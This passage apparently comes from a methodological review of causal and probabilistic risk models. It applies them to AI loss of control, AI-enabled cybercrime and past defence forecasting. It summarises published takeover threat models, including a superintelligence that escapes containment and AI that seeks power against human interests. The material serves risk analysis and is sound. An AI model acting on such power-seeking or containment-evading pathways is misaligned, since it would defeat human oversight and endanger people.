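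If people still have control in 2032, the chance of losing it to the second system is 1.81%, slightly below the 1.96% for the first. The chance for the second system is 1.26% after an incident with the first and 1.93% without one. An incident lowers the chance of weak oversight from 39% to 20%, whereas in the cross-impact balance it removed weak oversight altogether.

These figures hold only if the goals of the two systems are unrelated. If developers trained both in the same way, harmful goals in the first would make them more likely in the second. Suppose the chance for the second system is 60% if the first had harmful goals and 10% if it didn't, which keeps the overall chance at 20%. With this arrow added to the network, the risk from the second system is 2.35% after an incident and 1.47% without one, which reverses the earlier comparison. The incident still strengthens oversight, but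 it is also evidence that the second system has harmful goals.

### Published ways of joining the methods

*Combining morphological analysis and Bayesian networks for strategic decision support* (De Waal and Ritchey, 2007) recommends starting with a morphological field and turning it into a Bayesian network. Experts first agree on the variables and their states without having to think about causes. They then draw the arrows and fill in the probability tables.

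The example is a prototype for the Swedish Rescue Services Agency about the environmental damage from fighting fires. In workshops, six to eight fire chiefs and engineers, along with other specialists, chose seven variables, including the burning substance, the ground, the fire-fighting method and the likelihood that the substance would spread. A preliminary consistency check suggested which variables depended on which, such as the chance of spreading, which depended mainly on the method and the ground. At a later two-day workshop, fire chiefs and engineers decided which way each dependency ran, and the experts present supplied the probabilities. For burning plastic in a container on frozen ground near farmland, fought with uncontrolled water, the network gives a 55% chance of no significant environmental effect, 35% for a short-term effect and 10% for a long-term one.

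Joining the methods in this way transfers less than it seems to. De Waal and Ritchey did not carry out the full cross-consistency assessment, because they had already decided to build a network. The network received a list of variables, their states and some likely links. In the AI example, a strict test of which states can coexist would reveal only one of the five links, the one between harmful goals and lost control. A race can coexist with strong oversight, so the test would not show that races tend to weaken oversight. To find that link, the group has to ask which variables influence each other, which is already a step towards a causal diagram.

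The fire model also had an easier task than a threat model. Its users know what is burning and where, so the experts didn't need to agree on how common each kind of fire is. Nobody knows whether a future AI system will have harmful goals, and the overall risk is proportional to the probability that it will.

*A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) starts from a cross-impact matrix. Experts estimate how many times more likely one outcome becomes if another occurs, and mark the pairs of factors that give no useful information about each other once other factors are known. A program takes the factors one at a time and looks for the conditional probabilities closest to the experts' estimates. These probabilities and the marked pairs form a Bayesian network.

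They used the method to study what 3D printing might mean for the Finnish Defence Forces, with 11 factors and 177,147 scenarios. The experts answered on a scale from −3 to 3, which stood for multipliers from one third to three. Some answers were incoherent. According to one set, stable growth in the industry would make some of the possible printing costs more likely and none less likely, which is impossible because their probabilities have to add up to 100%. The program accepts such answers and finds a compromise.

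In the AI example, that scale would be too short. Harmful goals make lost control five times as likely (9.8% rather than 1.96%). With a multiplier of three, harmful goals would be present in only 3 × 20% = 60% of cases of lost control. The exclusion from the morphological field would disappear, and 40% of catastrophes would happen without harmful goals. A wider scale would avoid this, but someone has to notice the problem first.

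The program also has to choose among many distributions that fit the answers equally well. Roponen and Salo begin the search with equal probabilities, which tends to produce a nearly uniform distribution. They say analysts could add judgements about three or more factors where these matter. The multipliers don't determine the direction of the arrows, because each is the same both ways. For example, the multiplier between a warning incident and lost control is 1.3 both ways, which correctly describes what we would observe but not the effect of an incident. The analysts chose the order of the factors themselves, starting with global developments that the Finnish military can't affect.

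Salo and colleagues, whose limits on the risk don't require a network, work in five steps:

1. Define the scenarios.
2. Estimate the harm to expect in each scenario, or put limits on it.
3. Ask experts for limits on probabilities and on how much one condition changes the chance of another.
4. Calculate the lowest and highest overall risk that these answers allow.
5. Compare both with the highest tolerable risk.

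The system counts as safe if even the highest possible risk is tolerable, and as unsafe if even the lowest is too high. Otherwise, the analysts gather more information. Before each new question, the software can work out which answers are compatible with the experts' earlier ones, which keeps their answers coherent.

For the AI story, each scenario is a combination of the first four variables, and lost control is the harm. If we keep the analyst's figures for lost control in each scenario, the limits narrow as follows:

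| What the analyst has specified | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only how likely R, O, M and W each are | 0.28% | 6.00% |
| Also how likely M and W are to occur together | 0.60% | 4.00% |
| Also how likely every other pair is to occur together | 1.45% | 2.60% |
| Also the independence implied by the network's missing arrows | 1.96% | 1.96% |

If the tolerable risk is 3%, the pairwise judgements are enough to call the system safe, and if it is 1%, they are enough to call it unsafe. At 2%, the analyst needs more information. The network's figure of 1.96% falls just below that limit, but it depends on the assumption that the goals and any incident have no connection with oversight. An analyst who isn't sure of that assumption should report the range that the pairwise judgements allow.

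The limits describe only the current situation. The cross-impact ratios are again the same in both directions, so they don't show how the risk would change if somebody prevented the race or caused an incident. Salo and colleagues leave the effects of such actions on the probabilities to future work.

### What each conversion adds and loses

Every conversion in the example required judgements that the previous model didn't contain.

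| Conversion | Added by judgement | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Story to morphological field | The variables, their states, the time period and the excluded pairs | The order of events and any detail outside the variables |
| Field to cross-impact matrix | Initial probabilities, pairwise entries and a decision on whether entries describe evidence, order or cause | Exclusions, if the scale has no zero |
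| Matrix to cross-impact balances | Scores and the order in which variables change | Probabilities |
| Matrix to Bayesian network | The direction of arrows, the missing arrows and the effects of combined causes | The range of risks that the matrix allows, and loops |
| Single network to time steps | The length of a step, what carries over and which tables change | Feedback within a step |

Some of these judgements are easy to overlook because they come so early. Jackson and colleagues note that yes-or-no variables can leave out partial successes. In the AI example, a regulator with full information but no authority to stop the system counts as weak oversight, the same as no regulator at all, and none of the later steps can restore that difference.

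Leaving out an arrow can change how interventions compare even when it barely changes the total risk. The network has no arrow from the race to harmful goals, although hurried training might well produce them. If harmful goals have a 30% chance with a race and a 10% chance without one, their overall chance is still 20%, and the total risk rises only from 1.96% to 2.30%. But preventing the race would now lower the risk to 0.64%, close to the 0.60% achieved by guaranteeing strong oversight. Without the arrow, preventing the race was only half as effective as guaranteeing strong oversight.

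## Causal models of AI catastrophe built so far

Researchers building the published models faced the same choices as in the worked example, but with real evidence and disagreements. In the earlier models, they mostly set out which conditions lead to disaster and left the numbers for later. Since 2025 they have put far more work into quantifying the models, although the most fully quantified ones are about cybercrime rather than loss of control of AI.

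### Two early chains of conditions

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of disaster. An AI system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans, gains enough of an advantage to take over the world, and then causes a global catastrophe such as human extinction. The tree, which they called ASI-PATH, requires six conditions, all joined by AND:

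- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds a system that can start the process.
- Containment fails, so the system gains its advantage.
- People's attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the system from acting unsafely.

Six conditions with two states each have 64 combinations. This catastrophe occurs only in the one where all six conditions hold, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. Barrett and Baum took the conditions from published arguments, including disputed ones. In a dispute that bears on the fifth condition, for example, some researchers expect very intelligent systems to become cooperative by themselves, while others think that even the goal of playing chess well could lead a system to hoard the world's resources.

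They also added decisions to the tree by using an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for choices. The choices include review boards for risky research, restrictions built into an AI system, using some AI systems to stop others from gaining an advantage, and enhancing human abilities. Enhancement might help people keep up with AI, which would make containment less likely to fail, but the enhanced people might build the unsafe system themselves. Whether enhancement is worthwhile depends on which effect is larger, and the model has no numbers for comparing them.

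Barrett and Baum left the numbers out because estimating them properly would have taken much more research. Anyone who added them would have to allow for shared causes. For example, a race between developers could weaken containment and cut short the work on safe goals, so those two failures would tend to occur together. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligent system is not itself a catastrophe, so the model's top event is narrower than lost control in the AI story.

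*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first circulated in 2021, argues from six premises about the period up to 2070. It estimates the probability of each premise, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
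| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

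The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The estimates are conditional, so they can be multiplied even if the premises are not independent, as with a single path through an event tree. Halving any of the six estimates halves the result, so the model can rank interventions only by how much each one changes its own premise. But a real intervention may change several premises. For example, stronger oversight might make companies less willing to deploy a doubtful system and also make such a system easier to stop. If it halved both the fourth and fifth estimates, the risk would fall by three quarters, but the model has no variable for oversight that would show this combined effect. The estimates are also one person's judgement, and some critics object to multiplying so many premises.

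The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (2022) tried to map the disagreements behind such premises, for instance about how suddenly AI might improve. It built the map in software that can take probabilities, but its main result was the map's structure rather than an estimate of the risk.

### A morphological field filled in by survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, built a morphological field with 14 variables. Six describe how the technology develops, three cover the race and the main dangers, and five concern control, including who builds the system and how governments regulate it. Each variable has three or four states, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper's text counts 47 states, but its table lists 46.)

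Researchers at AI companies and universities, risk analysts, and people recruited through AI safety forums rated each state. The survey produced 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact, and many people found impact harder to judge.

| | Highest average ratings, out of 100 | Lowest average ratings, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | A sudden jump in AI capability (88), an arms race (86), AI that seeks influence (84) | Ideal corporate governance (12), international cooperation (13) |
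| Likelihood | Development in the US or EU (78), technical failure as the main danger (74), AI that misinterprets its objective (74) | AI of low capability (27), development outside the US, EU and Asia-Pacific (27), development by an individual (31) |

Kilian and colleagues express many of the likelihood ratings as percentages, but the ratings cannot be probabilities. The average ratings were 42 for high-level AI arriving within 20 years, 66 for 20 to 40 years and 43 for more than 40 years, which add up to 151 even though only one of the three can happen. Respondents rated each period separately, as the researchers had asked, so their ratings did not have to total 100. Scaling the averages down to total 100% gives 28%, 44% and 28%, but nobody asked the respondents whether they believed those figures.

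The larger gap is in how combinations of states were assessed. In a full cross-consistency assessment, a group would judge each of the field's 981 pairs of states from different variables. Kilian and colleagues removed logically inconsistent pairs, then scored the rest by averaging the two states' ratings. A sudden jump in capability, which had a likelihood rating of 45, scores 44 when paired with AI arriving after more than 40 years and 43.5 when paired with AI arriving within 20 years. Yet the survey showed a strong negative correlation between a sudden jump and the longest timeline, so averaging gives the higher score to the pair that seems less likely to occur together.

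They also calculated correlations between whole variables, such as 0.993 between the race and the developer, and −0.76 between risk and governance. These correlations describe how the ratings moved together, so the −0.76 does not show that better governance would reduce the risk.

The last step groups similar pairs into clusters, from which the researchers write their scenarios. The number of scenarios depends on how many clusters the researchers choose to make. The survey is more useful as a record of opinion in 2022. Respondents gave a sudden jump a likelihood of 45 and AI held by one small group a likelihood of 38. Kilian and colleagues took this as a sign of growing doubt about the older story in which a single system suddenly takes over.

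### Recent scenarios and the missing cross-impact study

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios for advanced AI in July 2025. Like the scenarios from the two-axis grid, they are few enough to remember. But each one fixes many conditions at once, so a reader cannot tell from the stories alone which condition causes the outcomes to differ. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reviews a qualitative scheme by Chin that is closer to a morphological field. The scheme describes each danger on seven dimensions, such as intent and reach, and then maps the steps from hazard to harm.

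Bales's account of interacting harms, also from 2025, would suit a cross-impact matrix because the harms do most of their damage through their effects on one another. The method could show when those effects become self-sustaining. For example, three of the harms, disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, could each be either severe or mild. A severe harm would add 1 to the score for each of the others being severe and subtract 1 from the score for each being mild. A mild harm would do the reverse.

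Only two scenarios are then consistent, one with all three harms severe and one with all three mild. If only one harm becomes severe, the other two give it a total score of −2 and it becomes mild again. If two become severe, they give the third a total score of +2 and it becomes severe as well. A policy that keeps one harm mild therefore makes little difference when the other two are mild, but a large one when either of them is already severe. The scores are invented, and real ones would be less even. Still, the example shows how "more than the sum of its parts" can be restated as claims about particular influences, which critics could dispute one at a time.

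None of the AI models described here is a cross-impact analysis. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues list fault trees, event trees, chain event graphs, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams as possible structures for AI risk models, but not cross-impact matrices. The closest models are the Cascade Institute's model of global crises and Ross's model of carbon emissions, and neither is about AI catastrophe. If anyone has applied cross-impact analysis to AI catastrophe, the work seems not to have influenced the AI models described here.

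### Risk in orders of magnitude

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the risk assessment methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Those methods divide a machine into components with known failure rates and combine the rates. Modern AI systems do not divide up this way, and they might develop ways to fail that nobody included in the analysis. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

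The framework begins with a list of the system's aspects, grouped into capabilities, knowledge of particular subjects, affordances (what the system's setting allows it to do) and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, assessors ask what harm could follow if the system is good at something, and if it is bad at it. They trace paths forwards from the aspects and backwards from the harms, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind every step. This makes it harder to consider only the dangers that are already widely discussed.

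For likelihood, the framework uses the formula

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse).

Assessors choose a band for the result, typically an order of magnitude wide. They combine this band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to get one of ten risk levels.

Wide bands are reasonable when the evidence is poor, but multiplying them increases the uncertainty. If each of the three factors lies between 1% and 10%, the product lies between 0.0001% and 0.1%, a thousandfold range. Assessors who want a narrower answer have to judge the whole scenario directly, which loses some of the benefit of splitting it into factors. The formula also fits misuse better than an accident or a system with harmful goals, where there may be no misuser.

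Wisakanto and colleagues have put the framework into a workbook that developers, evaluators and regulators can use to produce individual estimates and collect them in a report card. The workbook does not itself estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that the search may turn up an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their probabilities are also difficult to combine. Two scenarios with a 1% chance each have a combined chance of 2% if they never occur together but only 1% if they always do, and separate ratings do not show which figure is closer to the truth. Jackson and colleagues mention in their proposal for cyber thresholds that Wisakanto and colleagues note that a Bayesian network could be added on top of the pathways to represent such connections.

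### From a benchmark score to an annual loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of how AI changes the damage from cybercrime and espionage. They followed six steps, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out for AI risks in general:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
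3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI capability, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at each level of capability.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Every scenario uses the same basic formula:

annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

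Modest increases in several quantities can multiply into a much larger increase in expected loss than any one of them suggests. In an example with invented figures, 100 groups each try five times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for an expected annual loss of $10 million. If AI raises all four quantities by half, the loss rises about fivefold, to $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is 5.06.

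The researchers chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, much as in a morphological field. One set of categories gives 560 combinations. They cut these down by looking at what had happened before, what seemed realistic and where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. If AI increases the damage in most of the nine models, that is partly because the last criterion excluded scenarios where it was not expected to.

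#### How the steps of an attack combine

The chance of success covers several steps, all of which the attacker must complete. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 kinds. They left out a step if failing at it would not stop the attack. For each remaining step, an expert estimates the chance of success given success at the previous one and a benchmark score B:

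P(success) = ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B).

The full product rule would make each step conditional on all the earlier ones. The shorter version gives the same answer if an attacker can reach a step only by completing everything before it. But Murray and colleagues allow the order in the formula to differ from the order in the attack. The shorter version can then fail for the same reason that pairwise probabilities do not determine the joint probability in a cross-impact matrix. In the example with two coin tosses, it would give a 12.5% chance of all three events occurring, when the true figure was either zero or 25%. Experts will avoid the problem if they picture an attacker who has completed every step so far, so the wording of the question matters a good deal.

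Every uncertain step in this network depends on a benchmark score, so the network can represent the fact that an AI system good at one step tends to be good at the others. A model that ignores this can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers are equally likely to have a weak AI system, which gives each step a 20% chance of success, or a strong one, which gives each step 80%. Each step succeeds half the time on average, and multiplying five halves gives the whole attack a 3% chance. The correct answer is 16%, found by calculating the attack's chance of success with each kind of system and averaging the two.

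Dividing an attack into small steps makes each step easier to match to a benchmark and shows where a defence would help most. However, experts asked about a single route into a network cannot draw on their knowledge of other routes, including ones the modellers never thought of, as they could if asked whether a skilled attacker would get in. Experts may also picture different routes for different steps, in which case the product of their estimates may not correspond to any possible attack. The method paper recommends splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it, and avoiding steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path.

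#### Where the numbers came from

To estimate the quantities without AI, the researchers used case studies, official statistics and industry reports. Attackers publish little about failed attempts, and victims often keep quiet about successful ones, so published figures for the same quantity differ widely. A specialist reviewed each model. To test this review, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities with the reasons for them, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch gross errors, although the test involved only one reviewer.

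To measure AI capability, they used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, Cybench and BountyBench. Most of the other benchmarks they considered failed their criteria, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions. They asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI system could do, and to estimate the value of a particular quantity for attackers using that system. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters in several scenarios, so the experts had to infer it from technical skill. Touzet and colleagues criticise earlier work for choosing what to quantify based on which measurements are available, and this model still has that problem to some extent.

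The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine provided estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware against small firms. That model has ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of capability, so each specialist made 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the specialist's confidence that the true value lay within that range. For the other eight models, the researchers used panels of experts simulated by a language model.

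A program then turned the answers into probability distributions and drew values from them many times. It took all the values in each draw from one expert, because mixing one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage could produce a combination that neither believed.

#### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected loss above the level without AI. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. Estimated losses were higher still for AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their caution is justified because, in the one model that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase, in places more than ten times as large.

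The quantity that contributed most to the increase in losses varied across the nine models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Someone trying to reduce the losses therefore could not rely on one remedy for all nine. Murray and colleagues calculated each quantity's share of the increase by taking the logarithm of its change, since logarithms turn a product into a sum. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers, raised the chance of success by half and raised the damage by a fifth, total losses would be 3.6 times as large, and the three shares would be 54%, 32% and 14%.

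Four of the models formed two pairs, each with the same kind of attacker facing a small target in one model and a large target in the other, to test whether AI helps criminals move up to bigger victims. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this. In the infrastructure pair, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

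The two exceptions, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large firms, show how a modelling choice can affect a result. In both, AI appeared to lower the expected loss. Part of the explanation was that the simulated experts thought existing tools might get in the attackers' way. The other part was the shape of the distributions. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the program calculated the mean as

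(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is 10, in a range from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If the estimate with AI is 12, in a range from 6 to 18, the mean is 12. The most likely number has gone up by a fifth, but the mean has fallen by about half because the second range leaves out the extreme cases. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, so some of the apparent benefit of AI was probably an artefact of those ranges.

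### A network for setting thresholds

AI developers' safety policies usually define danger by what a system can do, for example whether it gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift". Jackson and colleagues propose replacing such phrases with probabilities from a Bayesian network. A developer or regulator could then require more safeguards for a system once the probability of crossing a threshold exceeds some level.

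AI crosses their sample threshold when it changes attackers' methods enough to outpace defences, or shifts the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically. They sketch a network for phishing to show how part of this could be represented. Some variables describe the attack, such as how well AI writes, and others describe the defence, such as email filtering. The arrows lead to a variable for whether an employee opens a malicious email. Each variable would have a few states, such as four for the growth in phishing due to AI.

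Including defences as variables can change a model's results substantially. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI filter detected 97.25% of phishing messages. If the filter catches the persuasive messages as often as the others, the click rate among people it protects would be 0.54 × 0.0275, or 1.5%. If half of all organisations used the filter, the average click rate would be 28%. Under these assumptions, how widely filters are adopted matters more than a moderate improvement in AI's writing, which a test of the AI system alone would not show.

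The network would also combine judgements with data. One way is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, an estimate of 20% with the weight of ten cases counts as two successes in ten. If 12 of 30 real cases then succeed, the new estimate is 14 out of 40, or 35%. The result depends mostly on the expert's view at first, and increasingly on the data as more cases are observed.

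This is still a proposal. Jackson and colleagues built small trial networks and published an illustrative diagram, but they have not calculated the probability of crossing a threshold. In their experience, scattered reports contain enough information, and most of the work would be extracting and combining it. They also warn that the network's structure, as well as its numbers, would need to be updated regularly. Even a good network would not determine what probability is intolerable, which is for society to decide.

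### Attack chains and system-level networks

The September 2026 workshop report by Jackson and colleagues compares attack-chain models, which follow one kind of attack from start to finish, with system-level networks, which represent the conditions that make attacks in general more or less dangerous.

| | Attack-chain model | System-level network |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Murray and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
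| Starting point | One combination of attacker, target and attack | A threshold for unacceptable risk |
| Main variables | Attackers, attempts, steps and damage | AI capabilities, access, attackers' behaviour and defences |
| Result | A distribution of annual losses | The probability of crossing the threshold |
| Defences | Part of each step's chance of success | Separate variables |
| Main weakness | Leaves out scenarios nobody chose | Probability tables that grow quickly and lack data |

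System-level networks and Murray and colleagues' attack chains are both Bayesian networks, but they differ in what their variables describe and what can be calculated from their probability tables. An attack chain needs only the probabilities along the path to success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network therefore cannot be used to calculate, for example, how likely success at one step is given success at another. An investigator reasoning back from an incident to its causes would need the fuller tables of a system-level network.

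On the other hand, it is easier to say what evidence would change an attack chain, because its variables are things like the number of attacks in a year, which someone could in principle count. A statement like "Attackers' methods have changed dramatically" is much harder to observe, so two experts might give it different probabilities only because they understand the words differently.

The choice of model should also depend on the decision it is meant to inform. Workshop participants pointed out that a handful of scenarios gives something like a lower bound on the total risk, because the omitted scenarios can only add to it. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough, so a developer seeking permission to release a system would need more than nine reassuring attack chains, however good each one was. The chains would be more useful to a company deciding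 which defence to buy, because it could see which step each defence makes harder.

Neither approach is good at representing how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Modellers could add time steps or simulate individual attackers and defenders, but the participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep even its static models up to date.

Many participants expected to need several models, and thought it might matter more for the results to match on the best intervention than on the size of the risk. For example, annual losses in one model might be $100 million, falling to $60 million with better detection or $80 million with staff training. In another, the same three figures might be $5 million, $3 million and $4 million. Losses are twenty times as high in the first model, but in both models better detection reduces them more than staff training does. This match would be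 persuasive only if the teams that built the two models had used different evidence.

### What exists for loss of control

The most detailed numbers belong to the models furthest from the catastrophe in the AI story.

| Model | Covers loss of control | Numbers | How it links conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Yes | None | AND and OR |
| Carlsmith | Yes | One person's six estimates | Each premise depends on the earlier ones |
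| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | Yes | Optional inputs | A map of disagreements |
| Kilian and colleagues | In part | Survey ratings | Averages and correlations |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Yes, as one danger among many | Bands chosen by the user | Paths traced from the system to the harm |
| Murray and colleagues | No | Distributions of losses for nine scenarios | Chains of steps |
| Jackson and colleagues | No | No calculated threshold | A proposed network of attack and defence |

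*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* is meant to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but does not claim to cover diffuse dangers that build up through cascading effects. This gap includes most of what Bales describes, and probably the slower AI scenario, in which people give up control through many small decisions.

Even for a sudden loss of control, two of the six steps would need rethinking. Step three estimates the harm without AI, which for cybercrime is large and partly documented. Without AI there is no loss of control to AI, so the baseline is zero, and applying a multiplier to it would still give zero. The experts would have to estimate the probability directly. Step two would also be harder, because the workshop report finds no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue for loss of control. Modellers would first have to agree on which steps lead to a loss of control, and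 only then could anyone estimate them.

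## The record in defence and intelligence

Defence and intelligence analysts have used these methods since the 1960s on problems that share some of the difficulties of AI catastrophe. The events are rare, adversaries hide what they are doing, and most of the numbers come from expert opinion. Much of this work was never checked against what happened, so we can often judge its coherence better than its accuracy.

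### A missile decision in hindsight

In their 1968 paper, Gordon and Hayward tested the cross-impact matrix on a past decision. According to Schindler, they applied it to the deployment of Minuteman, a US nuclear missile that had entered service six years earlier, and then to the future of transport. They made all the estimates themselves.

They therefore knew how the Minuteman decision had turned out when they chose the events and judged the influences. Under their rule for updating probabilities, that knowledge could have changed the result a lot. Suppose deployment starts at 50% and three events promote it. The probability rises to 89% if each event has a strength of 0.6 but only to 65% if each has a strength of 0.2, and either strength might seem reasonable to someone who already knew the answer.

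A test in hindsight can still expose a bad model. If the matrix had made Minuteman unlikely under every plausible set of strengths, it would have been missing something important. To support the method, though, the test would need estimates from people who didn't know the outcome, or who had written them down beforehand. Because a matrix that predicts deployment for every missile would get Minuteman right, the test would also need to include decisions that went the other way, such as the US cancellation of the air-launched missile Skybolt in 1962.

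### Ten respondents and an imaginary crisis

Schindler's own trial in 1979 used new estimates about an invented future, given by nine naval officers and a civilian professor from an intelligence class at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. In the scenario, a revolt in Baluchistan, which spans parts of Afghanistan, Iran and Pakistan, grows into a war involving all three countries and Soviet troops.

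The group thought of 29 events that might follow, and each member rated their probability and significance. Schindler added the two ratings together and picked the three highest-scoring developments and the three highest-scoring US responses:

| Event | Average initial probability |
|---|---|
| Soviet and Afghan forces gain control of Baluchistan | 60% |
| The Soviet Union builds up its Indian Ocean squadron | 80% |
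| The Soviet Union airlifts supplies to Afghanistan | 72% |
| The US sends a carrier task force to the Indian Ocean | 76% |
| The US evacuates civilians | 84% |
| The US offers to negotiate a ceasefire | 64% |

Even this first step depended on a debatable choice to add the ratings. The method's designers, Mitchell and Tydeman, multiplied them. Multiplying the group's average ratings would have replaced the evacuation with aid to Pakistan, so another team with the same ratings could have built a different model.

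Six events form 15 pairs, and each respondent answered five questions about every pair, 75 in all. In four of them, respondents estimated how the chance of one event would change if the other had already happened or failed to happen. In the fifth, they judged which would come first if both happened. Schindler averaged the answers and calculated the probabilities of the eight possible sequences for each pair, such as a Soviet naval build-up followed by a US carrier deployment.

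Every pair produced impossible results, with calculated probabilities ranging from −67 to 39. Schindler abandoned the planned analysis, which would have identified the most influential events, generated scenarios and compared the US responses.

He suspected that the questionnaire was at fault. Respondents had complained that it monotonously repeated the same few questions with different event numbers and used tortuous phrases like "prior non-occurrence". He also thought the order of the questions might have made people lose track of their earlier answers. He proposed an interactive program that would show respondents their previous answers and which further answers were compatible with them. More fundamentally, he wondered whether people think about connected events in terms of probabilities at all. During the brainstorming, they had tended to propose chains of events, each a response to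 the last.

But the figures in his appendix point to an error in the calculation. Exactly one of the eight sequences has to happen, so their probabilities should add up to 1. His add up to about 74 for one pair and −118 for another. The two initial probabilities, the five averaged answers and the requirement that everything add up to 1 are exactly enough to determine the eight values. For the naval build-up and the carrier deployment, solving those equations gives the last column of this table:

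| Settled first | Settled second | Schindler's value | Value that fits the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | Deployment | 120% | 38% |
| Build-up | No deployment | 12% | 6% |
| No build-up | Deployment | −120% | 10% |
| No build-up | No deployment | −39% | 3% |
| Deployment | Build-up | 75% | 24% |
| Deployment | No build-up | 12% | 4% |
| No deployment | Build-up | −55% | 12% |
| No deployment | No build-up | −14% | 3% |
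| Total | | −9% | 100% |

The build-up happens in four of these sequences. Their values in the last column add up to 80%, the group's initial estimate, and the column matches the other answers apart from rounding. The same equations give possible values for all 14 other pairs. So the group's average answers seem to have been coherent when read as statements about the order of events, and the planned analysis could probably have gone ahead. Some respondents may still have contradicted themselves, because averages can hide contradictions in one person's answers.

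Schindler ranked the impossible values to see whether they still held useful information. In seven of the 15 pairs, the rankings were symmetrical. If a sequence starting with an event ranked first, the matching sequence in which that event did not happen ranked last. If it ranked second, the matching sequence ranked second to last, and so on. He calculated that random rankings would show this pattern about 1% of the time, and concluded that the respondents had reasoned consistently in some way that probabilities did not capture.

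That inference looks weak. Four of the seven pairs fit the pattern only because he allowed ties or near-ties. In all seven, the faulty calculation had also given a positive value to every sequence that began with an event happening and a negative value to every sequence that began with an event not happening. This put the matching sequences in opposite halves of the ranking regardless of how the respondents reasoned, so 1% is the wrong figure for comparison.

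The trial still shows how tiring the method is, even with only six events. It provides little evidence about repeatability, because only one group took part, and none about accuracy, because the crisis was imaginary. No comparison group discussed the same crisis without a matrix. The most practical lesson may be that a program should check that its probabilities add up to 1 before anyone attributes errors to the respondents.

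### The CIA's experiments

The CIA used cross-impact analysis to study Rhodesia and Bayesian analysis to estimate the chance of war in the Middle East. In 1973 its director, William Colby, had told the agency to experiment with unconventional methods of political analysis. Heuer, who headed the division responsible, describes the results in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (1978). His 1979 book *Quantitative Approaches To Political Intelligence* has a chapter on each of these two studies.

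The agency first tested cross-impact analysis on Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, with experts supplying the events and the estimates. Heuer reports that the country analysts received the technique very well and thought it promising for analysing complex interactions. His account gives no forecast that a reader could check against what later happened.

The Heritage Foundation's *Rhodesia in Transition* (1978) describes how Prime Minister Ian Smith agreed with three nationalist leaders in March 1978 on a transition to majority rule. The agreement left out the main guerrilla movements, the war went on, and Robert Mugabe's party won the election that followed a new settlement in 1980. A fair test would have checked the probabilities the experts had given to such events and to events that never happened. The analysts' approval suggests that the exercise helped them organise what they knew, but it is not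 evidence that the exercise could predict events such as Mugabe's victory.

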